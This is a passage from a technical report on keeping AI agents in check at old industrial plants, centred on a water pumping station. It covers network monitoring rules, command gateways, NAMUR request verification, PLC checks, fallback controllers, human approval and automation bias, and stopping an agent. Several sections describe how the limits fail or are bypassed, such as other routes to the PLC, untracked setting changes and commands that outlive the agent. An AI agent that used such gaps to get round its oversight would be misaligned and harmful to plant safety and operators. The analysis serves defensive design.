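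It depends on favorable conditions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the program updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real operator would not have. Every run that Le and Stadler report also included an attacker, so the results don't show how often the program would reboot a plant that wasn't under attack, which is the figure an operator would want first.

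The penalties suggest that the program might reset tanks fairly readily. Le and Stadler compared it with a simpler program that resets a tank's process when the expected penalty for tampering exceeds a threshold based on the penalty for a reset. If the threshold is 3 points and the penalty for a tampered tank is 10, the simpler program resets the process once it estimates the chance of tampering at more than 30%. Near that threshold, about seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process.

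The counts also leave out the messages' contents. Orders to start and stop pump 2 are the same size, as are orders for 4.5 and 45 hertz. The six numbers don't include a tank level either, so the program could interrupt a process with no reading to show whether the tank was nearly empty or about to overflow. Le and Stadler say they have not yet considered operational safety but intend to.

An AI agent working at the plant would make the packet counts even harder to interpret. The replica's normal traffic consisted of routine polling and randomly timed activity simulating people. A legitimate agent that sent a burst of orders might look like an intruder, and one that sent a single disastrous order would barely change the count. Pogorelec suggests that a screen could show the probability that each computer has been compromised, without using the self-taught program. That seems a better use of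 packet counts for now, because a person could check the tank level before rebooting anything.

### How many sites monitor, and who will have to

Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (August 2026) reports that 46% of the industrial sites the company had assessed had adequate network monitoring. Dragos sells this kind of monitoring, and its clients may not be typical. Earlier surveys suggest that quality varies a great deal. In SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress*, 52% of respondents used monitoring designed for operational technology, up from 33% in 2019. Yet only 12% described theirs as extensive, according to SANS Institute's *The 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity*. Building controls may be further behind. gHale (2026), in *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk*, reports a Honeywell survey of more than 600 security leaders in which 16% said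 they continuously monitored over three-quarters of their building automation systems.

Parts of the North American electricity grid will soon have to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, where an intruder may already have got past the firewall. The requirement is in CIP-015, a standard from NERC, the body that writes the grid's reliability standards. FERC approved the first version on 26 June 2025. It also ordered NERC to extend the standard to the systems that control electronic and physical access, according to NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*. NERC's board adopted the second version on 17 June 2026, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved that version on 10 August.

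Neither version is enforceable yet. Dragos gives these dates for utilities under FERC's authority:

| From 1 October | What the standard will cover |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Main systems at control centres (first version) |
| 2029 | Access-control systems at control centres (second version replaces the first) |
| 2030 | Main systems at other sites, such as substations and power stations |
| 2031 | Access-control systems at those other sites |

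The standard is a security rule, and it would catch only some of an agent's mistakes. *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, a presentation from the Texas reliability organisation (Georgoulis, 2026), says the standard is meant to improve the chance of detecting "anomalous or unauthorized network activity". An agent that sends a permitted command at the wrong moment may not produce either kind of activity.

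The standard also leaves out much of the oldest equipment. NERC sorts grid systems by how much harm their failure could cause. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* says the first version covers all high-impact systems, but covers medium-impact ones only if they can be reached over a routable network from outside their protected zone. A medium-impact substation that the control centre reaches only by serial line would be exempt. The pumping station would be exempt too, because the standard does not apply to water utilities.

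## Limiting what the agent can command

By the time a network monitor reports that the agent has set pump 2 to 4.5 hertz, the PLC has already carried out the command. To prevent the mistake, something between the agent and the motor has to block the command.

### Where a command can be refused

The agent's software can offer it a short list of actions, such as "start pump 2" and "set pump 2's speed", with no general way to write to a register. The Digital Twin Consortium (2026), an industry group, says agents should not use industrial protocols directly. In its scheme, the agent works with a model of the plant, and other software translates the agent's decisions into the protocol. A short list prevents many mistakes, but it doesn't stop an intruder or an agent that finds another way to send messages.

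A command gateway is a separate device or program that passes, alters or blocks each command according to fixed rules. An old PLC doesn't check who sent a command, so the gateway is usually the last place where the agent's commands can be handled differently from an operator's.

Checks in the PLC's program apply to every command that reaches the PLC. This helps against an impostor, but it also puts operators under the same limits as the agent. If the program stops the pump after 30 minutes, it does so even when an operator has a good reason to keep pumping.

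A hardwired interlock uses switches and relays to physically prevent an action under certain conditions, such as running the pump when the tank is full, and no message can change its wiring. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and serves only to bring the plant to a safe state.

| Layer | Agent writes 45 instead of 450 | Impostor writes 45 | Relay welds shut |
|---|---|---|---|
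| List of actions | Refuses it, if the action has limits | No effect | No effect |
| Command gateway | Refuses it | Refuses it only if it passes through | No effect |
| PLC program | Refuses it | Refuses it | No effect |
| Interlock or safety system | No effect, unless designed for low speed | Same | Stops the pump, if it cuts the power separately |

### The gateway's rules, in order

Suppose the agent wants to raise pump 2 from 30 hertz to 45, so it asks to write 450 to the speed register.

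The gateway first checks the address and refuses any that is not on its list, which for this station might contain only the run and speed registers. One Modbus message can write to several neighbouring registers, so the gateway has to check all of them, not just the first. Register numbering can also cause errors. *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard for gateways between AI agents and old controllers, which no standards body has adopted. One of its examples writes to register 40001 by putting the number 40,001 in the message. By a common convention, 40001 is an engineer's label for the first register of its kind, which a message addresses as 0. On many PLCs, the example's message would reach the wrong register or none.

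The gateway next checks whether the value is within the permitted range. If the range is 300 to 500, it passes 450 and refuses 45. Refusing is usually better than altering, because a gateway that raised 45 to 300 would run the pump at 30 hertz, which nobody had asked for. In the same example, Sharif's gateway makes twelve checks in under two milliseconds. Eleven concern the message's format, its age, and the sender's identity and permissions, and only the last concerns the value. That last check is needed because a valid signature on a command to write 45 identifies the sender but doesn't show that 45 is right.

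A permitted value can still be unsafe if it is too far from the current one. Speeding up a pump suddenly can send a pressure surge along the pipe, so the utility might limit changes to 5 hertz a minute. The agent would then need three minutes to go from 30 to 45 hertz. Limits on the number of commands can also be too loose. A sample agent credential in Sharif's proposal allows 10 write commands a minute, which is enough to start and stop a pump 300 times an hour, though its motor might tolerate only six starts an hour.

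The gateway then checks the plant's mode. It should reject a start command while a technician is working on the pump or while the current sensor is out of service. Staff have to supply this information, through a switch wired to the gateway or a setting on the operator's screen, and the gateway should reject the command if the information is missing.

The limits should also depend on recent commands. If an operator stopped pump 2 a minute ago, the agent shouldn't restart it just because the tank is low, since the operator may have seen a leak. A gateway could block the agent from reversing an operator's command for an hour after it was given, if the operator's commands also pass through the gateway or the gateway can read them from the SCADA system.

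For riskier commands, the gateway can require confirmation before execution. Some protocols, such as DNP3, which many electricity and water utilities use, let the sender select an output and see the controller's reply before sending the command to operate. Modbus has no such step, so the gateway has to hold the command until it is confirmed. The gateway's reply should use ordinary units, because "pump 2 from 30 hertz to 45" is easier to check than "450". If a person has to confirm the command, the plant may change during the wait, so the gateway should repeat its checks on mode and recent commands afterwards.

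The last rule is that commands should expire. Sharif's gateway rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 30 seconds from its own clock, so an old "start" can't take effect when a delayed link recovers. Permission to keep running should expire too, in case the agent crashes with the pump on. The timer for this should be at the pump rather than in the gateway, because Sharif requires a failed gateway to block all traffic, including the stop command.

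### Verification of Request

NAMUR's Open Architecture sends monitoring data out of a plant through a side channel and also has a path back in. Requests on that path go through a set of checks called Verification of Request, which NAMUR published in 2025 as recommendation NE 178. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, built a version of these checks on a single industrial computer and tested it in a laboratory with one valid request and seven cases that should fail.

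| Step | What it settles | What failed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who is asking, and what they may change | An unknown user, and a known user without permission |
| Request verification | Whether the request is complete | A request with no description |
| Mapping | Which values in the control system would change | A change that no rule covered |
| Propagation | Holds the request in a queue until its turn | An attempt to fetch from an empty queue |
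| Acceptance | Whether the equipment is ready | A request made while a required person was absent |
| Mapping verification | Whether the new values are plausible | A value outside the permitted range |

The system differs from an ordinary gateway mainly in how it maps requests to control values. The valid request specified a type of change (motor speed), a module and a value of 700 revolutions a minute, and the system looked up which control value to write. An agent that makes such requests never handles register numbers, so it can't choose a forbidden one or get the scale wrong. The engineer who writes the mapping rules can still make either mistake. If a request affects several values, the system changes all of them or none.

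The last step calculates the final value from the current one. Suppose an agent twice asks for a 30% increase in the speed of a pump running at 30 hertz. The first request raises it to 39 hertz and the second would raise it to 50.7, so a limit of 50 hertz blocks only the second request, even though the two are identical.

All eight test cases gave the intended result. The tests show that the checks work, but not how well they would work on an agent's varied requests, because each check had only one case and operators sent the requests by hand. Zhao and colleagues say that industry has not yet fully put NE 178 into practice, and that most existing implementations are proprietary, from companies such as ABB and Emerson. Zhao and colleagues' version can also read from Modbus devices, which makes it more relevant to old plants.

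None of the six steps, as described, checks a request's age. The sample request had a creation time of 19:00 but reached the system at 19:13, perhaps because someone typed the time by hand, and the system accepted it. Because the queue survives a power cut, a request to start the pump could wait for hours and run when the power returns, unless the acceptance rules include the tank level.

*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) applied an earlier draft to a water tank. An outside program could only request that the inlet valve open or close. Before closing the valve, the system read the tank's level and refused the request if the level was below the midpoint of its normal range. It reported a request as "implemented" once it had changed the valve's variable, and the paper states the assumption that the valve itself had moved. Sharif's example makes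 the same assumption, labelling a Modbus reply "verified_and_executed" when "written" would be accurate.

NE 178 also keeps plant details out of its replies, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*. This protects the owner's know-how, but an agent told only that its request failed may keep trying slightly different values.

### A person's signature on each action

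A 2026 design by Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski requires a person to approve every physical action with a cryptographic signature before the equipment carries it out. An agent built on a language model looks up the equipment's technical data in a standard digital description and proposes an action. The design uses OPC UA, a newer industrial communication standard in which a program can call a "method", a named operation with defined inputs. An agent might call a method to run pump 2 for 20 minutes instead of writing a 1 to register 12. Once approved, the method runs within limits that the PLC enforces. If the signature covers the exact action and its inputs, nobody can substitute a different action after the approval.

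Graul and colleagues tried it on two laboratory tasks. A maintenance task took 14.9 seconds from start to finish, including 1.7 seconds of processing, and a scheduling task took 62 seconds, including about 15 seconds of processing. Each figure comes from one scripted run, so these times can't be used to estimate how long a person needs to judge a real request.

An old PLC can't offer methods or check signatures, so a converter would have to turn each approved call into an ordinary, unsigned Modbus message.

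### Checks inside the PLC

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 recommendations, advises engineers to keep interlocks, timers and start conditions in the PLC and out of the operator's screen. Disabling a button on the screen doesn't stop a command that arrives over the network by another route. The PLC also has more recent readings than the control centre.

The list recommends checking values in the PLC even if the screen already checks them. When a value is out of range, the program can flag the event and either substitute a harmless default or keep the last valid value. In one example, it replaces an out-of-range valve pressure with zero. Engineers have to choose the default for each piece of equipment, because zero could be the most dangerous speed for a cooling pump.

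The program also has to check timer settings. If the agent can write to the register that holds the 30-minute limit on pumping, it can change the limit to 300 unless the program rejects anything over 30. For motors, *Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests separate start and stop outputs and a delay before each restart. It also suggests grouping all the registers that outside systems may write to in one block. The agent could then write its requested speed to that block, and the program would copy it to the working register only after checking it.

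After a power cut, register 12 may still hold a 1, and the pump would then start without a new command when the power returns. The list advises engineers to define a safe state for restarts. For this pump, that probably means staying off until a new command arrives, with an alarm so that someone can restart it before the tank runs dry.

Many owners of old PLCs can't add these checks, because they have lost the program's source files or would lose the vendor's support. For connections to outside companies, *Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests a separate PLC that buffers the data and blocks unwanted writes to the owner's equipment. The same arrangement would suit an agent. The new PLC would check the agent's commands, and the old one would still switch the pump.

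### When the agent does nothing

A gateway can refuse bad commands but can't supply missing ones, so if the agent stops sending commands, the tank can run dry without the agent breaking any of the rules above.

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have been able to check thoroughly. The complex controller runs the plant as long as the plant stays within safe bounds. If the plant gets too close to those bounds, a small piece of switching logic hands control to the simple controller. This general approach is called runtime assurance, and it is appealing for AI because nobody has to prove the complex controller correct.

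For the tank, the simple controller could be a fixed program that starts the pump below 2 metres and stops it at 3. The switching logic has to hand control to that program while it can still prevent harm. Suppose the logic relies on the level sensor, which reports every 15 minutes, and one reading gets lost. In the 30 minutes without a reading, the pump can raise the level by 1.0 metre if there is no demand. The tank overflows at 5.0 metres, so the program should take over at 4.0. With the pump off and demand at its highest, the level falls by 0.5 metres in the same time, so taking over at 1.0 metre leaves at least half a metre in the tank. Between 1.0 and 4.0 metres, the agent can run the pump at any time.

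This works well for a tank because stopping the pump is nearly always safe for a while. A distillation tower halfway through a startup may have no simple action that is safe. The Digital Twin Consortium warns that halting an agent abruptly can leave equipment in an unsafe state, and it calls for falling back gradually to simpler control modes. NAMUR's related recommendation for outside programs that continuously adjust a plant, NE 194, defines a standard procedure for switching such a program on and off and limits on the values it sends. In either arrangement, a person should decide when the agent gets control back. Otherwise, the agent and the fallback controller may keep taking over from each other.

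The simple controller still uses the same sensor and the same relay as the agent.

### The tank with limits

Suppose the utility sets two limits on the agent. Permission to pump lapses after 30 minutes, and pumping may start only if a reading taken since the pump last stopped shows the tank's level below 3.5 metres. The station's PLC enforces the time limit, but the gateway enforces the level limit because the tank's sensor reports to the control centre, not to the PLC.

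The pump delivers at most 100 cubic metres in 30 minutes, which raises the level by 1.0 metre. As long as the relay works, the level therefore can't pass 4.5 metres, whatever the agent does. The reading may be several minutes old, but this is safe because the level can only fall while the pump is off.

Now suppose the relay's contacts weld together during a run that began at 3.5 metres, with no demand.

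| Minutes after start | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 m | The agent starts the pump |
| 30 | 4.5 m | Permission lapses and the PLC removes its voltage, but the pump runs on |
| 30.5 | 4.52 m | The current sensor's alarm goes off and a technician sets out |
| 36 | 4.7 m | A level switch trips a separate breaker, if there is one |
| 45 | 5.0 m | Without the breaker, the tank overflows |
| 70.5 | 5.0 m | The technician switches the pump off by hand |

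The list of actions, the gateway and the PLC all act through the welded relay, so none of them can stop the pump. The current sensor gave enough warning in the earlier example because the failure came at 3.0 metres. At 4.5 metres the warning would come too late, because the process safety time is 15 minutes and the technician needs 40.

The breaker has to cut the motor's supply without using the PLC or the relay. The level switch is at the tank, a few miles away, so it needs its own cable or radio link to the station. Engineers usually design such a breaker to stay closed only while it receives a signal, so that a cut cable stops the pump. However, a faulty link also stops the pump, and someone then has to drive out and reset the breaker before the tank empties.

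A utility that won't pay for this could lower the limits instead. The level can rise by 1.35 metres in the 40.5 minutes before the technician switches the pump off. Permission would therefore have to lapse by the time the level reaches 3.65 metres, and pumping could start only below 2.65 metres. The utility would lose 0.85 metres of usable storage.

The breaker can fail too, and how often depends on testing. If the level switch sticks once in 50 years on average and technicians test it once a year, it will typically stay stuck for six months before anyone finds out:

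share of time out of order = failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2 = 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%

Engineers grade safety instrumented systems by how often they fail when needed. Safety integrity level 1 covers systems that fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100, and level 2 covers those that fail between one time in 100 and one time in 1,000. A 1% failure rate that sounds low for one station can still cause repeated overflows across a large utility. If a utility has 300 stations and a relay welds at each of them once in ten years, it has 30 welded relays a year. If every relay welded when its tank was nearly full, a safety system with a 1% failure rate would let one tank overflow about every three years.

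### Keeping the safety system out of reach

The level switch and breaker contain no software, so neither an agent nor an intruder can reprogram them. Larger plants often use programmable safety controllers. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached such controllers through the plant's network, using malware known as Triton or Trisis. The controllers had a key switch that could block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt.

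A safety system should have no inbound connection from any network the agent can use, and someone should turn the controller's key switch to "run" and remove the key. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends an alarm whenever a PLC leaves run mode, with a reminder towards the end of the shift. The agent can still read the safety system's measurements. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* also suggests a firewall that makes the safety registers read-only and logs any attempt to write to them.

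Sharif's proposal is more permissive, letting agents with the strongest credentials send safety-critical commands, including emergency shutdowns, if two gateways verify them. But credentials don't prevent a genuine agent from making a mistake. There is a case for letting an agent request a shutdown, since shutting down usually makes the plant safer, but there is little case for letting it change the safety system's settings.

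### How limits fail

Commands that are safe individually can be unsafe in sequence. Suppose the utility forgets to require a new level reading between stopping the pump and restarting it. A reading of 3.4 metres arrives, the agent starts the pump, and the next reading gets lost. After 29 minutes the agent stops the pump, with the water at 4.37 metres, and immediately starts it again. The gateway's latest reading is still 3.4 metres, so the gateway allows the command, and the PLC lets the pump run for up to another 30 minutes. A minute later a reading of 4.4 metres arrives, but the level limit applies only to starts. Without the separate breaker, the tank overflows 19 minutes after the second start, even though every command was within the limits.

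A limit that is right for one operating mode can also be wrong for another. The 4.5-metre figure holds only if one pump is running. If an operator is already running pump 1 overnight to use cheap electricity and the agent starts pump 2, the inflow could double to 400 cubic metres an hour. The level would then rise from 3.5 to 5.0 metres in 22.5 minutes, before permission lapsed. The gateway has to detect that pump 1 is running, and the breaker has to cut power to both pumps.

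People bypass interlocks that trip unnecessarily, as at Taum Sauk. The level switch in the tank example is 0.2 metres above the highest normal level partly to avoid false trips. When technicians bypass the switch for maintenance, the agent should lose the start command, just as it does when a sensor fails. Sharif requires a physical key to bypass a gateway and a separate log of each use. Both requirements would be sensible for interlocks too.

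The gateway's rules don't apply to commands that reach the equipment by another route. A vendor's remote connection may lead straight to the PLC, or the agent may be able to click the buttons in an operator's SCADA session. CISA says intruders have exploited unrestricted remote access for vendors and operators, and that logins shared between office and plant networks give them another way in. Zhao and colleagues' design could leave a similar gap because optimisation software installed on the gateway computer counts as trusted and skips the identity check. An agent installed there would skip it too.

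At the pumping station, the radio link is the hardest path to close. A gateway in the control centre can't stop a message that someone else transmits on the same channel, so the utility has to buy and maintain a gateway for every station and put it between the radio and the PLC. To look for other paths, the utility can log in with the agent's account and check that a harmless command fails by every route that bypasses the gateway.

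## Keeping people able to approve, stop and take over

Fixed limits can block many bad commands, but people still have to approve doubtful ones, stop the agent when it goes wrong and run the plant without it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the joint guidance cited earlier, is the main official advice on this. CISA and ASD's ACSC published it on 3 December 2025, and the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK helped to write it.

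### What the agencies advise

Under the guidance, people are responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through their existing change process. If it changes control logic, CISA and ASD's ACSC want certain triggers to require a person to step in. A trigger can be a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. At the pumping station, a person might have to step in when the level is above 3.5 metres, when a motor draws current while register 12 holds a 0, or when an operator starts the second pump.

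The agencies also want every process that AI runs to be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control. Owners should decide beforehand how poor the AI's output has to be before the plant switches back. Their safety procedures and incident plans should cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, but a better model would still have to rely on a tank level reading that is 15 minutes old.

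The guidance doesn't list which decisions count as safety decisions. Choosing the cheapest hour to pump, within fixed limits, probably doesn't count, but deciding that a rising level reading is only a sensor fault clearly does. An owner could overlook a case in between, in which a language model sorts the alarms and chooses which ones the operator sees.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the agent asks to run pump 2 for 30 minutes, and the station has the current sensor described earlier. With so little telemetry, the approver needs four things:

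| The approver needs | For this request |
|---|---|
| The intended effect | The tank rises by 0.5 to 1.0 metres in 30 minutes |
| The age of each reading | Level 2.1 metres, 11 minutes old; motor current zero, 6 seconds old |
| What will confirm success | Normal motor current within 30 seconds, then two level readings at least 0.25 metres apart |
| How to undo it | A stop command; if the pump runs on, a technician 40 minutes away |

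The level may have changed in the 11 minutes since it was read. If the pump has been off, customers may have drawn 18 cubic metres and the level could now be 1.9 metres. If an operator has been running the pump, the level could be almost 2.5 metres. An approver who sees only "2.1 m", without the reading's age, can't allow for either possibility.

If nobody can fill in the third row, the approver should normally refuse. For some requests, the fourth row is impossible to fill in. For example, nobody can remove an overdose of chlorine from a tank without draining it. These requests need a clear warning that the action is irreversible.

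The readings should come directly from the SCADA system or the sensors. If they come from the agent's summary, the approver is checking the agent's proposal against the agent's own account of the plant. The agencies also suggest that operators request an explanation of the AI's reasoning, but they call it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial plant. An approver who has the four rows can at least refuse a bad request without knowing why the agent made it.

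### How many alarms and requests one person can handle

The people who approve requests also answer alarms. For each alarm, according to Chemical Engineering, an operator has to notice it, investigate it, decide what to do, do it and check whether it worked. One alarm every 10 minutes, or about 150 a day, is likely to be acceptable, but problems begin above that rate, according to the magazine.

The Center for Operator Performance, an Ohio consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University to test whether the industry's accepted alarm limits were right. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes them. In the first, engineering and construction management students ran a pipeline simulator at five alarm rates. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in 10 minutes, but significantly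 more slowly at 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, called the drop in performance between 10 and 20 severe, and found that people responded faster when the display grouped alarms by priority. An article with the same title as Uhack's recommends at most one alarm a minute.

That is ten times the magazine's rate. The two figures probably conflict less than they seem to, because the students were there to answer alarms, while the magazine's figure leaves time for an operator's other work.

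Approval requests use up the same time. If a utility has 300 stations and each starts its pump four times a day, a person who approves every start gets 1,200 requests a day, or more than eight every 10 minutes. Even without counting alarms, that is close to ten, the highest rate the students handled without slowing down. It makes more sense to let the fixed limits handle routine starts and send a person only the unusual ones. If one start in 20 is unusual, the approver gets 60 requests a day, or one every 24 minutes.

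CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI can also raise false alarms of its own, which distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

### Why approvers miss wrong proposals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this bias in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

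| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. According to the review, the AI was simulated and the figures don't carry over directly to practice. They apply even less directly to a control room, where an approver may be looking at a motor current rather than an image. But wrong suggestions were common in the experiment, so the radiologists had far more practice at spotting them than an approver would. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 starts, the approver in the example above would see about one bad request among the 1,200 received each day.

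A more accurate agent may not help the person approving its actions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so people are less able to catch the errors that remain. Training people, prompting them to check and letting them experience automation failures have done little to reduce it. People who checked other references made fewer errors from this bias, but some still missed the mistake with the right information in front of them.

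Persuasive writing might make this worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation from a language model discourages people from working out an alternative. The idea is plausible, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly. The orthopaedic review also distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the automation gave no signal. Someone whose only job is approving requests is at risk of the second error, because a crashed agent sends no requests even if a tank is emptying.

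A utility could put some wrong requests into a training simulator and count how many its staff approve, which would show how much protection approval adds. At many sites, approval may add too little protection to replace separate limits and sensors.

### Working out the tank's time budget

In the tank example, the process safety time after a failed stop at 3.0 metres is 60 minutes if nobody is drawing water. Before the technician sets out, the operator has to look into the evidence, which might take 10 minutes. Earlier calculations for this tank left out that delay.

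| Step | Level poll only | With a motor-current sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives | 15 min | 30 s |
| Operator investigates and decides | 10 min | 10 min |
| Technician drives out and stops the pump | 40 min | 40 min |
| Total | 65 min | 50 min 30 s |
| Compared with 60 minutes | 5 min too late | 9 min 30 s to spare |

If the level poll is the only source of delay, about 17 cubic metres of water overflow. If the evidence takes 19.5 minutes to arrive, the longest delay calculated earlier, the total is nearly 70 cubic metres.

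The current sensor brings the total down to about 50 minutes, but the spare time is easy to lose. Demand is lowest at night, when the technician may be asleep at home, and 10 minutes to get up and dressed would use up all of it. The utility could cut the total to 40 minutes 30 seconds by sending the technician at once and investigating during the drive, but some trips would be wasted.

Allowing time for people to decide also tightens the agent's limits. The level can rise by 1.68 metres in 50 minutes 30 seconds, so people can recover from a failed stop only if the level is no higher than about 3.3 metres when it happens. The earlier limit of 3.65 metres, for a station without a separate breaker, allowed no time for deciding. If each run can add a metre, the agent may start the pump only below 2.3 metres.

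The 10 minutes is a guess until someone measures it. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure such times from ordinary control-system logs, without eye trackers or electrodes. In the study, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One measure was the time from the start of a fault until the person switched a valve from automatic to manual. In the hardest scenario, with a flood of alarms, the fault was in a cooling system that only a worker out in the plant could repair. The person in the control room had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until it was fixed.

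Amazu and colleagues note that real plants store records of manual interventions but rarely analyse them. A utility could start by using its own records to measure the time between each alarm and the call to the technician, with a separate figure for night shifts.

### Stopping the agent may leave the pump running

"Stop the agent" can mean three different things, and an operator in a hurry may do the first and assume the other two have happened.

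| Action | What can still go wrong | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The pump keeps obeying the last command | No new requests from the agent's account |
| Cancel its pending commands | The pump still keeps running | Nothing left in the gateway, the SCADA server or any schedule |
| Bring the plant to a safe state | The equipment may not obey | Motor current falls to zero and the level stops rising |

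Suppose the agent starts the pump at 2.0 metres and plans to stop it at 3.0. At 2.5 metres an operator notices odd behaviour and shuts the agent down. Register 12 still holds a 1, so the PLC keeps the pump running, and the only program that would have sent a stop command is no longer running. With no demand, the tank overflows 75 minutes later unless a time limit in the PLC or a person stops the pump first. Equipment can keep running unmonitored, as Polish wind and solar farms did when they kept generating unseen by the grid operator.

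Commands can be pending in several places. The agent may have scheduled a start for 2 a.m. on another server. The gateway may be holding a request until someone confirms it, and the SCADA server may be resending an order that the radio link lost. A queue that survives a power cut, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' request system, will also survive someone switching off the agent's computer. Changed settings are easy to miss because they aren't in any queue. If the agent lowered the level at which the PLC starts the pump, the PLC will keep using the new level. An operator who takes over therefore needs a list of the agent's recent changes and the values they replaced.

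The December 2025 guidance covers falling back to manual control but not what to do about commands that are already waiting or in force, so an owner has to write that part of the procedure.

The order of the three actions matters too. It is better to block the agent first, at the gateway, because this takes one setting and leaves the operator's own commands working. If the operator stops the pump first, the agent may start it again. Unplugging the SCADA server to silence the agent would also prevent the operator from commanding the pump. Once the agent is blocked, the operator deals with the pump straight away if it is doing harm, and clears the queues afterwards, since the gateway can hold back any queued commands that have to pass through it. Commands already past the gateway need clearing before the operator deals with the pump. Whoever sets up the stop button should test it on a running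 pump, because the one at Buncefield had never been connected.

### A safe state differs from plant to plant

CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that each sector has its own safe states and procedures. One button that switches everything off would suit the tank but could be dangerous elsewhere.

The tank's pump can safely stay off for at least three hours if the tank level starts at 3.0 metres. But shutting off an identical pump would be dangerous if it were draining a tunnel or cooling a reactor.

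A gas furnace has to be shut down in sequence. The fuel has to stop, but the fan usually has to keep running to clear unburnt gas, which could explode when someone relights the burner. Parts that rely on cooling water still need it while the furnace is hot. If an agent has been controlling fuel, air and water, cutting off all its outputs at once could stop the fan and the water along with the fuel. In a glass furnace, even shutting off the heat can ruin it, because the glass sets inside.

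A breaker on a power line may have no position that is always safe. Opening it cuts off whoever depends on the line, perhaps a hospital, and can overload other lines. If two parallel lines each carry 60% of their rated load and one opens, the other has to carry about 120%. Closing the breaker can be worse, since a crew may be working on the line. When the agent fails, it may be safest to leave every breaker where it is until a person has checked the grid.

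For each piece of equipment the agent controls, the owner needs to write down the safe state, the steps that lead to it and how long the plant can stay in it. In the middle of an emergency, an operator can't work this out for a furnace.

### How long people can run the plant by hand

People can take over manually only if they still know how. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared 795 earlier examinations with 648 later ones, and something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.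 But if the doctors did lose skill, they lost it quickly, since the later examinations took place within about three months of the AI's introduction.

Pump operators may lose their manual skills more slowly, or may never have had much practice. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, warned in November 2026 that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The coalition took that figure from the survey of 696 practitioners cited earlier, which SANS (2026) presented on 10 November. According to Zorz, the survey question was about producing safely by hand for more than 48 hours without a central control system.

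| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

The remaining 11% presumably said they were not capable. These are people's own estimates, and Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools, sponsored the survey. The large "did not know" share is the most useful result, because a site can find out by running a drill. Only 29% of respondents tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. In 2023, 56% of organisations told SANS that they had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual running during a cyber incident, but evidently a site that has practised its plan can't always follow it for two days.

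Senior executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. Every executive who answered expected production to continue if the office network were fully compromised; 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% for a time on manual controls. The two surveys covered different situations, and SANS doesn't give the number of executives. The same executives reported that their incident drills require IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline operators, who would work the manual controls, in only 58%.

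Forty-eight hours may also be too short a test. In 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, the facility or system was down for 8 to 30 days, and in another 11% for one to three months.

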